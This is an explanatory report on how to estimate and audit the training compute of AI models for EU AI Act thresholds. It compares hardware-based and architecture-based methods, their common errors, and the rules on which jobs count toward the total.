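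Erben and colleagues list "GPU utilisation logs" for the whole training period and MFU among the documents that a regulator would need to verify a hardware-based estimate. The logs can help confirm that the chips were in use when the developer says they were, but the regulator needs the MFU for the multiplication.

### An average has to match its hours

In the Commission's formula, U is the average over the same period as L, but in practice the two numbers often come from different systems, which may start timing at different points.

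*OmniPilot* (Balamurugan and Bush, 2026) reports GPU telemetry from the Kempner Institute's cluster, collected from DCGM every 60 seconds to build a tool that recommends which GPUs to use for running trained language models. Averaged over whole jobs, SM activity was 21% and power draw was 132 watts. Averaged only over the period when the model was answering requests, the figures were 51% and 189 watts. The whole-job averages included software startup, when the chip did little work.

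Recording when the serving period began and ended, and leaving out everything else, changed the figure. They attribute the problem to the 60-second interval between readings, but a whole-job average would still have included the start-up even with more frequent readings.

Either average can be used to count operations if it is multiplied by the hours it covers. If we assume for simplicity that operations are proportional to SM activity, multiplying the serving-period average of 51% by the length of the whole job would overstate the total by a factor of 2.4. Multiplying the whole-job average of 21% by the serving period alone would understate it by the same factor. An operator's accounting record gives the length of the whole job, while a developer's performance figure is more likely to describe the period when everything was working.

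These jobs ran finished models, and start-up should take up much less of a training job that lasts three days. But training also has unproductive time. In a short 2024 essay, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark estimated the cost of reaching the legal thresholds, then multiplied it by 1.5 to cover bugs and cluster problems. If a developer measured 40% utilization during normal running and its billed hours were 1.5 times its productive hours, the average over all billed hours would be about 27%.

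A well-run project may lose far less. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures lowered MFU by only 1% during the training of Meta's Llama 3, even though they occurred about every three hours. This figure is compatible with Clark's allowance, which is a rule of thumb that covers human mistakes as well as broken chips. But the difference between the two makes it hard to correct for unproductive time without evidence from the run itself.

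Telemetry can also contain gaps that look like idleness. If an engineer pauses DCGM's profiling to use another diagnostic tool, DCGM returns blank values for every GPU that the same monitoring process covers. On some chips, DCGM can't collect all its measurements at once, so it alternates between groups of them, which can produce zeros at short sampling intervals. An analyst who averages those zeros with the real readings will underestimate utilisation.

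The effect of a long interval between readings depends on the type of reading. The ordinary "GPU utilisation" figure covers at most the last second, so a tool that collects it once a minute misses at least 59 seconds out of 60. According to the slides *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026), one of NVIDIA's newer monitoring interfaces takes its figures from counters that accumulate between readings, so even widely spaced readings don't miss any bursts of work. Occasional snapshots probably still give a fair average for a training run that does nearly the same thing every few seconds on thousands of chips.

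Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept the average number of GPUs taking part, their average utilisation and the total running time, rather than require logs of individual chips. They expect a hardware failure about every half hour at 100,000 GPUs, which would make those logs unwieldy.

### Which peak to use

A chip has a different peak speed for each number format, and halving the number of bits typically doubles that speed. These are the peaks of the matrix units, in trillions of FLOP/s, from NVIDIA's datasheets for the A100 and H100. The H100 comes in two versions, SXM and PCIe.

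| Number format | A100 | A100, sparse | H100 SXM | H100 SXM, sparse | H100 PCIe | H100 PCIe, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 (for 32-bit data) | 156 | 312 | 494 | 989 | 378 | 756 |
| FP16 and BF16 (16-bit) | 312 | 624 | 989 | 1,979 | 756 | 1,513 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | none | none | 1,979 | 3,958 | 1,513 | 3,026 |

The "sparse" columns apply when a developer has set half of a model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip the multiplications by zero. NVIDIA doubles the peak to reflect this and calls the result "effective" performance, so the doubled figure includes multiplications that the chip never carried out.

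The H100 datasheet gives only the figures with sparsity, which it marks with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a page for users of a German university cluster, states that the values without sparsity are half as large. Clark's essay makes the same correction and notes that sparsity generally isn't relevant to training and that the datasheet doesn't explain this.

The table's layout makes mistakes easy, since 1,979 is the right figure for an H100 working in 8-bit formats but twice the right figure for 16-bit formats. Applying the largest number on the datasheet, 3,958, to a 16-bit training run will overstate the compute by a factor of four.

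If a developer did use the sparsity feature in training, Erben and colleagues would count only the operations on nonzero parameters. This suggests using the ordinary peak even then, because the doubled peak counts skipped operations. Many large models are sparse in a different sense. These "mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. They need no special peak, because the unused parameters take up no computing time and so don't add to the hardware-based count.

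The conversion also depends on the version of the chip. A scheduler entry such as "gres/gpu:h100" may not distinguish SXM from PCIe, and the SXM version's peak is 31% higher. Mistaking PCIe chips for SXM chips would alone use up most of the Commission's 30% margin. Centres usually publish which version they have, as Tübingen does, so this mistake is easy to avoid.

### Pairing a percentage with its peak

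Converting a utilisation figure into operations requires knowing which peak it refers to. Suppose a developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic on H100s, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second. That is 40% of the 16-bit peak and 20% of the 8-bit peak, and either percentage gives the correct rate when multiplied by its own peak. Applying the 40% to the 8-bit peak gives 800 trillion, which is double the actual rate, and applying the 20% to the 16-bit peak gives 200 trillion, which is half of it.

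The mistake is easy to make because analysts often receive the percentage and the peak separately. A developer may keep quoting 16-bit percentages after moving to 8-bit training so its engineers can compare new runs with old ones. An operator's records don't help catch the mistake. Balamurugan and Bush collected records of about 500,000 jobs from the Kempner cluster and found that the scheduler's database didn't include the model or the precision. They could identify only 903 of the jobs as running the kind of software they were studying.

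The simplest protection is to report H × U as a single number, the operations each chip achieved per second. This number is 400 trillion in the example and does not depend on which peak the developer chooses.

Reusing an old percentage of peak is also risky when the number format changes. Clark assumed 8-bit training at 40% of peak and arrived at 3.47 million H100-hours for 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the 7.0 million needed in 16-bit arithmetic at the same percentage. The hours would halve only if everything in a training run sped up as much as the arithmetic. Some of the delays that keep a chip below its peak, such as waiting for other chips, don't shrink in proportion, so a run that moves to 8-bit numbers will probably achieve a smaller share of the higher peak.

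Most training runs mix number formats. The matrix multiplications may use 16 or 8 bits while smaller steps between them use 32. Erben and colleagues recommend using the accelerator's peak throughput for the format of the matrix multiplications and ignoring the 32-bit steps, which add a negligible number of operations. If the format changes between phases of training, they use the peak for each phase's format.

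The conversion is harder when matrix multiplications are split between number formats, because the average peak depends on whether the split is measured by time or by operations. An H100 that spends half its time on 8-bit work and half on 16-bit work has an average peak of 1,484 trillion FLOP/s. If half of the operations are 8-bit, the 16-bit half takes twice as long, and the average peak is 1,319 trillion FLOP/s. If a developer reported only "half in FP8", the analyst would not know which average to use, leaving an uncertainty of about 12%.

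Erben and colleagues also consider a chip that trains one model in 16 bits while running another in 8. The utilisation reading can't separate the two programs, so they recommend using the peak of the smallest format, here 8-bit, and accept that the result may be too high. They see this as the cautious choice for a rule about risk, and they expect such sharing to be rare in the largest training runs. But the Commission's margin limits overestimates as well as underestimates, and choosing too high a peak can inflate the total by as much as a factor of two, so a developer that followed the advice could produce an estimate that the guidelines don't accept.

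### What a default assumption costs

An outsider who doesn't know a run's utilisation has to assume a figure, and the public evidence for choosing one is limited and mostly old. The range of 20% to 60% in Erben and colleagues' study comes from work published in 2022. Clark quoted about 46% for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google language model from the same year. He assumed 60% for A100s, based on what he called "anecdata". Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 reported 38% to 43% for the largest model, depending on the set-up.

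When Meta announced Llama 4 in 2025, it reported 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU for a model it was training in FP8 on about 32,000 GPUs. If those were H100s, that is 39% of their 16-bit peak or 20% of their 8-bit peak, so the run's utilisation could be near the middle of the usual range or at the bottom, depending on which peak is used. Such disclosures are unusual. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that, among developers of models specialised in reasoning, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute.

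If the true utilisation can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, no single default stays within the Commission's 30% margin for every run. The default would have to be at most 29% to cover a run at 20%, but at least 46% to cover one at 60%. A default of 40% is accurate enough for runs between 28% and 52%, but it overstates the compute of a run at 20% by a factor of two and misses a third of the compute of one at 60%. The Commission's default of 50% covers runs from 35% to 65%, which includes PaLM and Llama 3, but it overstates a run at 20% by a factor of two and a half. These ranges assume that the hours, the chip type and the number format are exactly right, although the 30% margin has to cover errors in those as well.

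A developer can avoid this loss of accuracy. Erben and colleagues expect every major developer to keep careful accounts of its compute costs and the efficiency it achieves, because so much money is involved. If a developer has measured an average efficiency of 40% and the true figure is 42%, its estimate is off by about 5%. An operator with only its own accounting records would be far less accurate. For the hypothetical job with 512 H100s, it could only narrow the total to between 2.6 × 10²² and 7.9 × 10²² FLOP, even if it knew that the customer had trained in 16 bits.

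## How do record-based figures compare with estimates from a model's design?

An architecture-based estimate counts the operations that a model's design requires for a given amount of training data. Unlike a hardware-based estimate, it needs neither utilisation figures nor machine records.

### Six operations per parameter per token

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, almost every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Passing a token forwards through a model with P parameters therefore takes about 2P operations.

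The software then works backwards through the model's layers to find out how to reduce the error. It calculates how the error depends on each layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them, and on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the previous layer. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes about 4P operations. Adjusting the parameters adds little computation, because the software usually does it once for a large batch of examples.

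Each token costs about 6P operations in total, so training on D tokens costs:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

D counts a token every time the model trains on it. The Commission's "Model G" has 2.6 billion parameters and made 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion and the compute is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the dataset's size as D would give 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

By convention, a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. Chips usually perform the pair as a single instruction, which manufacturers count as two FLOP when they state a chip's peak performance. Epoch AI warns that some profilers, programs that measure what other software does, count it as one. A developer that took its operation count from such a profiler would report half the conventional figure.

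### Where the formula needs correcting

The European Commission gives the formula 6PD for "some dense large language models" and defines P as the total number of parameters. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, so P should then be the number active for each token, as Erben and colleagues recommend. Which count is used can determine whether the law applies. For example, a model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, well below the European threshold. Counting all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it.

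Some active parameters are not used in arithmetic either. A model first looks up each token in a table of numbers called the input embedding, which requires no multiplication. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own training work, leaves this table out of P. In large models, the table holds a small share of the parameters.

The formula also omits the work of comparing tokens with one another. Nearly all language models are transformers, which compare each token with others in the same passage through a mechanism called attention. These comparisons use no parameters and take more work per token as the passage gets longer. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for language-model infrastructure, adds a term for them, equal per token to 12 × the number of layers × the width of the attention layers × the length of the passage.

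For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. It trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of its training on passages of 131,000. The extra term comes to 8% of 6P for the shorter passages and 134% for the longer ones. This term counts comparisons between each token and the whole passage, but a language model only looks back at earlier tokens, so the necessary work is half as much, or 4% and 67%. Weighting these figures by their share of training gives a correction of about 7%. Erben and colleagues report almost the same difference, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation.

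They recommend the simple formula for most purposes and a more detailed one for training that consists mainly of passages above 100,000 tokens. Small models need the detailed formula at shorter passage lengths, because attention makes up a larger share of their operations. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on building training software, reports that with passages of 4,096 tokens, attention makes up 18.8% of all operations in a model with 500 million parameters and 26.5% in one with 130 million. Models that small rarely come near a legal threshold. In the Beam project's pre-training, attention accounted for about 2% of operations.

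Developers sometimes freeze most of a model and train only a part, for example to teach a language model to interpret images. A frozen parameter costs four operations per token instead of six, because the software skips the calculation that would have told it how to adjust that parameter. It still has to carry the error back through the frozen layers to reach the parts being trained. (If everything being trained comes after the frozen layers, it can skip that too, and the cost falls to two.)

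Training a model with 70 billion frozen parameters and 1 billion new ones on a trillion tokens would take about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, counting four operations per token for each frozen parameter and six for each new one. Applying 6PD to the whole model gives 4.3 × 10²³, about 50% too high, while applying it only to the new parameters gives 6 × 10²¹, which is far too low.

One correction that Erben and colleagues suggest is doubtful. For BitNet, a design that stores each parameter in a single bit, they would reduce the factor of 6 to as little as 0.16 by dividing it by the energy saving, which is about 38-fold. But energy and operations are different quantities. Replacing every multiply-and-add with an addition alone would halve the number of operations, and the Commission counts all floating-point operations equally, regardless of how much energy each uses.

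### How well the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and a regression of one on the other had an R² of 0.897. Erben and colleagues also cite a 2022 finding that the two methods typically agree and differ by at most a factor of two, even when analysts have to guess some of the inputs.

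R² is the least informative of these numbers for a threshold report because it measures how closely the points follow a line, not whether the two methods agree. If one method had given exactly double the other for all 23 models, R² would still have been 1.

The average difference is harder to dismiss because it is about as large as the error the Commission permits. A report 1.4 times the true figure is just inside the margin, but a report that is too low by the same factor is outside it. Some pairs were further apart. If the factor is always the larger estimate divided by the smaller, a mean of 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.68 implies that at least one pair differed by more than a factor of two.

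Erben and colleagues proposed that developers calculate both estimates and report their geometric mean, which is about 18% above the lower figure when the two differ by a factor of 1.4. An annex to the same study instead specifies the harmonic mean, which would be about 17% above the lower figure. Averaging is more accurate than either estimate only if their errors tend to cancel, and if one estimate is right, averaging it with the other introduces error. The Commission didn't adopt the proposal.

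The sample consists of models whose developers chose to publish their size, data, chips and hours. It is reasonable evidence that both formulas work when applied carefully by someone with no stake in the result. The sample excludes the largest closed models because their developers publish too little, and a developer close to a threshold does have a stake in the result.

Whether the two estimates agree also depends on where the utilisation figure came from. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind the database, states that hardware-based estimates typically require an assumption about utilisation, usually 30–50% for large training runs. The institute therefore prefers to count operations when it has the information. If an analyst assumed 35% for a run that achieved 50%, the resulting disagreement comes from the assumption and is little evidence about the method. If the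 developer published its own utilisation figure, the two estimates may agree for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

### Why agreement can be automatic

Developers usually publish utilisation as MFU, and they calculate MFU from the speed at which the model processes tokens. A run that processes D tokens in L seconds, on N chips with a peak of H, has an MFU of:

U = 6P × (D / L) / (N × H)

If an analyst puts this U into the hardware-based formula, N, L and H cancel:

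N × L × H × U = 6 × P × D

When model FLOP utilization (MFU) is calculated from a model's parameter count, the hardware-based estimate is equivalent to the architecture-based one. The Beam report calculates MFU from six times the active parameters, so multiplying that MFU by the matching machine time and the hardware's peak throughput would return 6PD.

Suppose a developer ran the invented job of 512 H100s for 72 hours and reported an MFU of 40% for a model with 70 billion active parameters. The hardware-based estimate is 5.25 × 10²² FLOP. At that MFU, the model must have processed 125 billion tokens, so 6PD is also 5.25 × 10²². If the developer miscounted and the model has only 35 billion active parameters, the true compute and MFU are half the reported figures. The two estimates still agree because both depend on the wrong parameter count, the hardware-based one through the MFU. An error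 in D would affect both estimates in the same way.

The comparison can still reveal a mistake about machine time if the hours come from the operator and the MFU from the developer. If the operator's records show 20% more GPU-hours than the developer used to calculate its MFU, the hardware-based estimate will be 20% above 6PD. Such a gap can have an innocent cause. The Beam project reached an MFU of 21% in steady running but averaged 18% over all the training steps it ran, because the software was slow after each restart. Multiplying the 21% by the time for all those steps would give an estimate 17% above 6PD.

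Underreporting is harder to detect. A developer that reported only half its training tokens would also have to report half its actual model FLOPs utilization (MFU), say 20% instead of 40%, but 20% is not unusual.

### Utilisation from the chip

An independent check on P and D needs a measure of utilisation that isn't calculated from them. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, tested one at NVIDIA. They corrected the chip's tensor activity for clock speed by multiplying it by the ratio of actual to maximum speed. Tensor activity and clock speed can both be measured without knowledge of the model.

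The first tests used single matrix multiplications, for which the exact number of operations can be calculated. The chip readings were typically one to two percentage points too high because GPUs process matrices in blocks of fixed size, fill incomplete blocks with zeros and do the arithmetic on the zeros as well.

They then compared the readings with the MFU reported by 608 real training jobs, which used between 8 and 5,888 H100s. The averages were almost identical, 25.0% from the chips and 25.1% from the training software, but the two figures often differed for individual jobs, and their correlation was only 0.53.

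Much of the disagreement came from errors in the training software's operation count. For one job, which trained a mixture-of-experts model on 288 GPUs, the software reported an MFU of 54.27%, which would have made it one of the most efficient jobs on the cluster. The chip readings gave 25.58%. The model compressed its data from a width of 2,048 to 512 before passing it to the experts, but the software calculated the experts' work at the full width. A corrected formula gave an MFU of 18.45%. The software also miscounted operations in models that mix several kinds of layer, because it treated every layer as an ordinary transformer layer. Pedersen and colleagues found 82 jobs affected by these errors, and the correlation of 0.78 in the paper's abstract excludes them.

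A developer that relied on that software's count for the 288-GPU job would have reported about three times the true compute, and both of the Commission's methods would have produced the same wrong figure. NVIDIA researchers made this mistake even though they had every reason to get it right. Pedersen and colleagues expect such errors to become more common as model designs diverge from those the formulas describe.

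The two measures agreed more closely in large jobs, which are the ones that matter for thresholds. Among jobs with at least 768 GPUs, the gap averaged about 2% to 12% of the reported MFU, depending on job size. In a separate run on 6,144 newer GPUs that lasted about 30 days, the averages were within one percentage point of each other. These gaps are well within the Commission's 30% margin, but all the evidence comes from one company measuring its own chips.

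Energy use is a weaker alternative. Erben and colleagues suggest inferring machine hours from the electricity a training run consumed and comparing the result with the developer's estimate. This could confirm that the chips ran for as long as the developer claims, but it does not reveal utilisation unless the analyst also knows how much power the chips draw at different levels of work.

### Repeated work

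Chip readings include repeated work, which the Commission lets developers leave out. During the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass also uses. Storing them all can take more memory than the chips have, so many training programs discard some activations and recalculate them when the backward pass reaches the layer that produced them.

If a program repeats the entire forward pass, each token requires another 2P operations, and the chips perform 8PD instead of 6PD. A developer that reported 8PD would overstate its compute by a third, or 25% of the reported figure. That would leave only five percentage points of the permitted margin for all other errors. Any model with a true figure above 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would also appear to exceed the 10²⁵ threshold.

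Recomputation inflates the estimate only when the utilisation figure comes from the chip, because model FLOP utilisation (MFU) excludes it by definition. If the developer repeated every forward pass, the analyst should multiply the result by three quarters. Many programs repeat only selected steps, and the right factor then lies between three quarters and one. The operator can't tell from its records which activations the program discarded, because that setting is in the developer's software.

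Full recomputation can also explain chip utilisation readings up to a third above the reported MFU. In NVIDIA's 288-GPU job, the readings were still 39% above the MFU after the correction, which full recomputation plus some padding with zeros would be enough to explain. Neither can explain a reported MFU of 54% when the chips show 26%, because both raise the chip reading.

### Which method suits which purpose

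| | Hardware-based | Architecture-based |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | chips, hours, number format, utilisation | active parameters, tokens, passage lengths, frozen parts |
| Likely errors | wrong utilisation or wrong peak | wrong formula for an unusual design, work missing from the token count |
| Before training | needs a forecast of utilisation | follows from the planned model and data |
| What it discloses | scale and efficiency of the hardware | size of the model and its dataset |
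| Separating techniques | only if they ran at different times or on different chips | one formula for each technique |

Erben and colleagues mainly recommend hardware-based measurement for regulation. They consider it simple to carry out, and it works for any training technique, including those with no formula yet. It protects trade secrets better, because developers guard the size of their models and datasets more closely than their utilisation. A cloud company could also confirm part of a hardware-based estimate.

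The argument about trade secrets is much weaker if the utilisation figure is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), because a regulator can't check an MFU without the numbers of parameters and tokens, which the developer hoped to keep secret. Using readings from the chips instead would avoid the need to disclose those numbers.

Others prefer to count operations. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article in the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues that counting operations generally gives more accurate results, while the hardware-based method is often easier for complex designs. It adds that reporting only the hardware and the training time is "not an acceptable substitute" for an operation count. That objection applies only to accelerator-hours reported alone, because a developer that also reports a measured rate of operations per chip supplies the missing information.

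Erben and colleagues favour hardware-based measurement when the law requires a total over a whole phase of training. When the law treats particular techniques differently, they say that only the architecture-based method is detailed enough. They advise against excluding techniques from the total, but the Commission's guidelines contain several exclusions. One is recomputation, which is hard to isolate because it runs on the same chips and at the same time as the work that counts. A developer can often isolate other excluded work, such as evaluations of the finished model, because it tends to run as separate jobs.

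The architecture-based method can separate the compute used by each model in a training job. In an example from the same study, the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 405B on pairs of better and worse answers. The model being trained needed 6PD FLOP, and a frozen reference copy needed 2PD for its forward passes. For 150 million tokens, the total is about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a quarter of it from the reference copy. GPU-hours for the same job couldn't be divided this way if both models shared the chips.

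The hardware-based method has its clearest advantage in reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own attempts at a task and trains on the results. Erben and colleagues discuss AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing one move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, because the program explored many possible continuations. Training on that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. An estimate from the number of training examples would therefore have captured about 0.2% of the compute.

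The gap is smaller for language models but still large. Suppose a model writes eight answers of equal length to a question and trains only on the best one. Generating each token takes at least one forward pass, or 2P operations, so the eight answers take at least 16P for each token of the chosen answer. Training on that token takes another 6P, which brings the total to at least 22P, but a developer that used the number of training tokens for D would report 6P. The architecture-based method can count the generation compute if the developer also logs every token the model generated, including those in discarded answers.

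Machine hours include both generating answers and training if the records cover all the chips involved. A single utilisation figure may not cover both, because developers often generate answers on one group of GPUs and train on another. The Beam report notes that its training speed in this phase depended partly on the supply of finished answers. The training group's MFU doesn't measure the generating group's utilisation, so each group needs its own average.

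## Which recorded hours count towards a model's training?

Besides training the model they release, developers use their accelerators to try out ideas, generate data, test half-finished models and restart runs that crashed. Only some of this work counts under the law, so a developer has to sort its jobs before adding up their hours.

### The Commission's list

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To assess whether a model has systemic risk, the developer uses the broader cumulative amount. A job that generates training data can therefore count towards the 10²⁵ threshold but probably not towards the 10²³ one.

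Under the general rule for the broader count, developers should include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission considers an exhaustive list unfeasible because training methods change quickly, so it gives examples of what to count and leave out.

Developers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data (training examples written by a model), including examples they later discard, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. If a developer merges several sets of trained parameters, or starts from an existing set, the compute that produced those parameters counts too.

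Several of the exclusions concern helper models. In distillation, a model learns to imitate a "parent" model. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the trained model's answers, and a value function predicts how well an unfinished attempt will score.

| Work | Does the Commission count it? | Can someone identify it from an accounting record? |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | yes | partly: a long job on thousands of chips stands out, but the record rarely names the model |
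| Generating non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples | yes | rarely: the job can look the same as serving a model to customers |
| Training parameters that the developer later merges | yes | no: the merge happens after the job has ended |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | no | no: the entry is the same as for private data |
| Evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | no | only if it ran as separate, clearly named jobs |
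| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | no | sometimes, from the project account or the job's small size |
| Training the parent model in distillation | no | only if it had its own account or job names |
| Training reward models and value functions | no | not if it ran inside a reinforcement-learning job |

Most of these distinctions depend on what a job was for and what happened to its output, and what happens to the output can change after the job has ended. The Commission excludes failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. If a developer shelves a dataset from such an experiment in March and trains on it in June, the March hours become part of the total, although nothing in the accounting database has changed.

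The Commission says developers "need not" include the excluded work. This suggests that a developer who can't separate it from the rest may count it, at the risk of crossing a threshold unnecessarily. It is unclear from the guidelines whether the surplus would count against the 30% error margin.

The exclusion for distillation parents is hard to apply from job records. Developers may leave out the training of a distillation parent "whether or not" it is the same model as the one they are reporting. Suppose a developer uses an early version of its model to teach a later one. If the later version starts from the early version's parameters, the rule on existing parameters should bring the early training back into the count. The exclusion seems to apply if the later version starts from scratch, but the job records could be identical in both cases.

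### A narrower rule for synthetic data

Erben and colleagues proposed that a computation should count if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

Most synthetic data fails this test because a developer could use it to train any other model, just like a standard dataset. Erben and colleagues would therefore exclude the compute used to generate it. They point out that auditors would struggle to tell which text in a dataset came from a model, let alone which model. They also want to treat developers that generate their own data the same as those that buy it. But they acknowledge that recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission followed the recital.

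Their test can count part of a procedure's compute and exclude the rest. In the Allen Institute's fine-tuning on better and worse answers, they would exclude the compute for writing and rating the answers, since others could reuse the rated answers. They would count the forward passes in which the frozen reference copy calculated each answer's probability, because those probabilities are useful only for training this particular model.

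The choice of rule changes which records a developer must keep. Under the narrower rule, records of its training and reinforcement-learning jobs would cover nearly everything. The Commission's rule also requires records of every job in which any model generated private training data. Another team may have run those jobs months earlier, on machines that were also processing customers' requests. The accounting entry for such a machine covers both uses, so the developer would have to log the tokens generated for each.

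The exclusion for public data also looks easy to exploit. A developer just above the threshold could publish a synthetic dataset and subtract the compute used to generate it from the total. The Commission excludes this compute because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data, but that reason applies only to others who download the dataset, since the developer that generated it knows its origin.

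The two sets of rules differ even more when a developer builds a model from existing ones. Suppose it combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into a mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's rule appears to give 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's 10²⁵, because they expect the combination to draw on existing abilities more than it creates new ones. They concede that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no sign of anyone doing so. When a developer averages the parameters of several models into one, Erben and colleagues would count any shared training once and add the separate training of each.

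Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. This would spare developers a lot of work on small jobs, but they would still need a rough total for the untracked work to know it is below 20%. GPU-hours by project account would probably be enough.

### Counting the whole project

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, have the opposite concern, that developers will move work into whatever category the rules exempt. They propose counting all the compute a developer uses to develop a model, including failed branches, data preparation, evaluation and the training of any models it is distilled from. They would also count unnecessary operations that the hardware performs, such as multiplications by zero.

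Their example of the danger is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the model from which V3 learned by distillation. Because the Commission excludes parent models, a compute report could omit their training in the same way.

A reasonable argument for the exclusion, though, is that counting the parent in full would put a small, weak student model above the threshold just because it had a large teacher. It would also count the compute of a parent with twenty students twenty times. Erben and colleagues add that nobody can reliably work out how much of a parent's training compute to credit to the student.

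Casper and colleagues allow two exemptions. The first covers open models and datasets that a developer obtains free from others, because the compute used to make them is often impossible to trace and anyone can use them. To close the loophole this creates, they suggest still counting the compute behind anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. The Commission's exclusion for public synthetic data has no such safeguard.

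The other exemption covers work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests or testing it for national security risks. It is meant to avoid discouraging safety work by developers close to a threshold. Developers would have to give an auditable justification for each exemption. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because it is often hard to separate from training that improves capabilities. The Commission counts all updates to the model's parameters, whatever their purpose. In most cases the amounts are probably too small to matter. Erben and colleagues estimate that all the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3's largest model took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, and refusal training would be only part of that.

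Under the remaining principles, developers could use reasonable estimates when they cannot obtain exact figures, but would have to produce itemised reports that an auditor can check. Regulators would set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update both regularly.

A hypothetical project shows how much the three approaches' results can differ. The figures are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the European threshold is 10.

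| Work | Compute | Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial runs for this model | 1.0 | – | – | 1.0 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.6 | 1.6 | – | 1.6 |
| Pre-training up to a shared checkpoint | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| The branch that became the released model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Two abandoned branches | 3.0 | – | – | 3.0 |
| Training a reward model | 0.3 | – | – | 0.3 |
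| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Capability evaluations | 0.2 | – | – | 0.2 |
| Tests for national security risks | 0.1 | – | – | – |
| Total | 14.9 | 10.3 | 8.7 | 14.8 |

The model is above the threshold under the Commission's rules and below it under those of Erben and colleagues, entirely because of the synthetic data. If the developer published that data, the total under the Commission's rules would fall to 8.7 as well.

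Correctly converting all the project's machine hours gives 14.9. This almost equals the total under Casper and colleagues' principles, so an operator could confirm most of such a total without knowing what each job did. It is 45% higher than the Commission's total, just outside the margin permitted for an estimate. But even the broadest rule requires someone to decide where a project begins. Casper and colleagues accept that basic research a developer later uses in several models will remain a grey area.

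### Abandoned branches

The ledger leaves the two abandoned branches out of the Commission's total, but the guidelines don't explicitly address this case. They exclude compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans. That exclusion fits if the engineers only learnt from the branches what to avoid. It fits less well if the developer trained three candidates side by side and released the best. The Commission counts discarded synthetic samples because the developer needed them to make its selection, and by the same reasoning the two candidates it didn't release would count.

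Erben and colleagues would not count discarded branches, which they treat as contributions to general knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, would also leave them out, and Casper and colleagues criticise its guidance for this reason.

If the developer averages the parameters of all three branches instead of choosing one, the Commission's total rises from 10.3 to 13.3, and Erben and colleagues' total rises from 8.7 to 11.7. Averaging takes very little computation. A regulator looking at the accounting records would see the same long jobs in both cases, and perhaps one extra job lasting a few minutes.

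### Crashed runs

When a run crashes, the hours that count depend on its last usable checkpoint. The first attempt of the invented job held 512 GPUs for 19 hours before a node failed. If the program had saved a checkpoint an hour before the failure and the developer resumed from it, 9,216 GPU-hours contributed to the final model, and the parameter updates from the last 512 GPU-hours were lost.

The Commission doesn't discuss lost work. Under its general rule, the lost hour seems not to count because it contributed nothing to the model's capabilities. If the checkpoint was corrupt and the developer started again from the beginning, none of the 9,728 GPU-hours would count. The accounting record would show a node failure after 19 hours in either case. (Casper and colleagues' principles would count all 19 hours, so the checkpoint wouldn't matter.)

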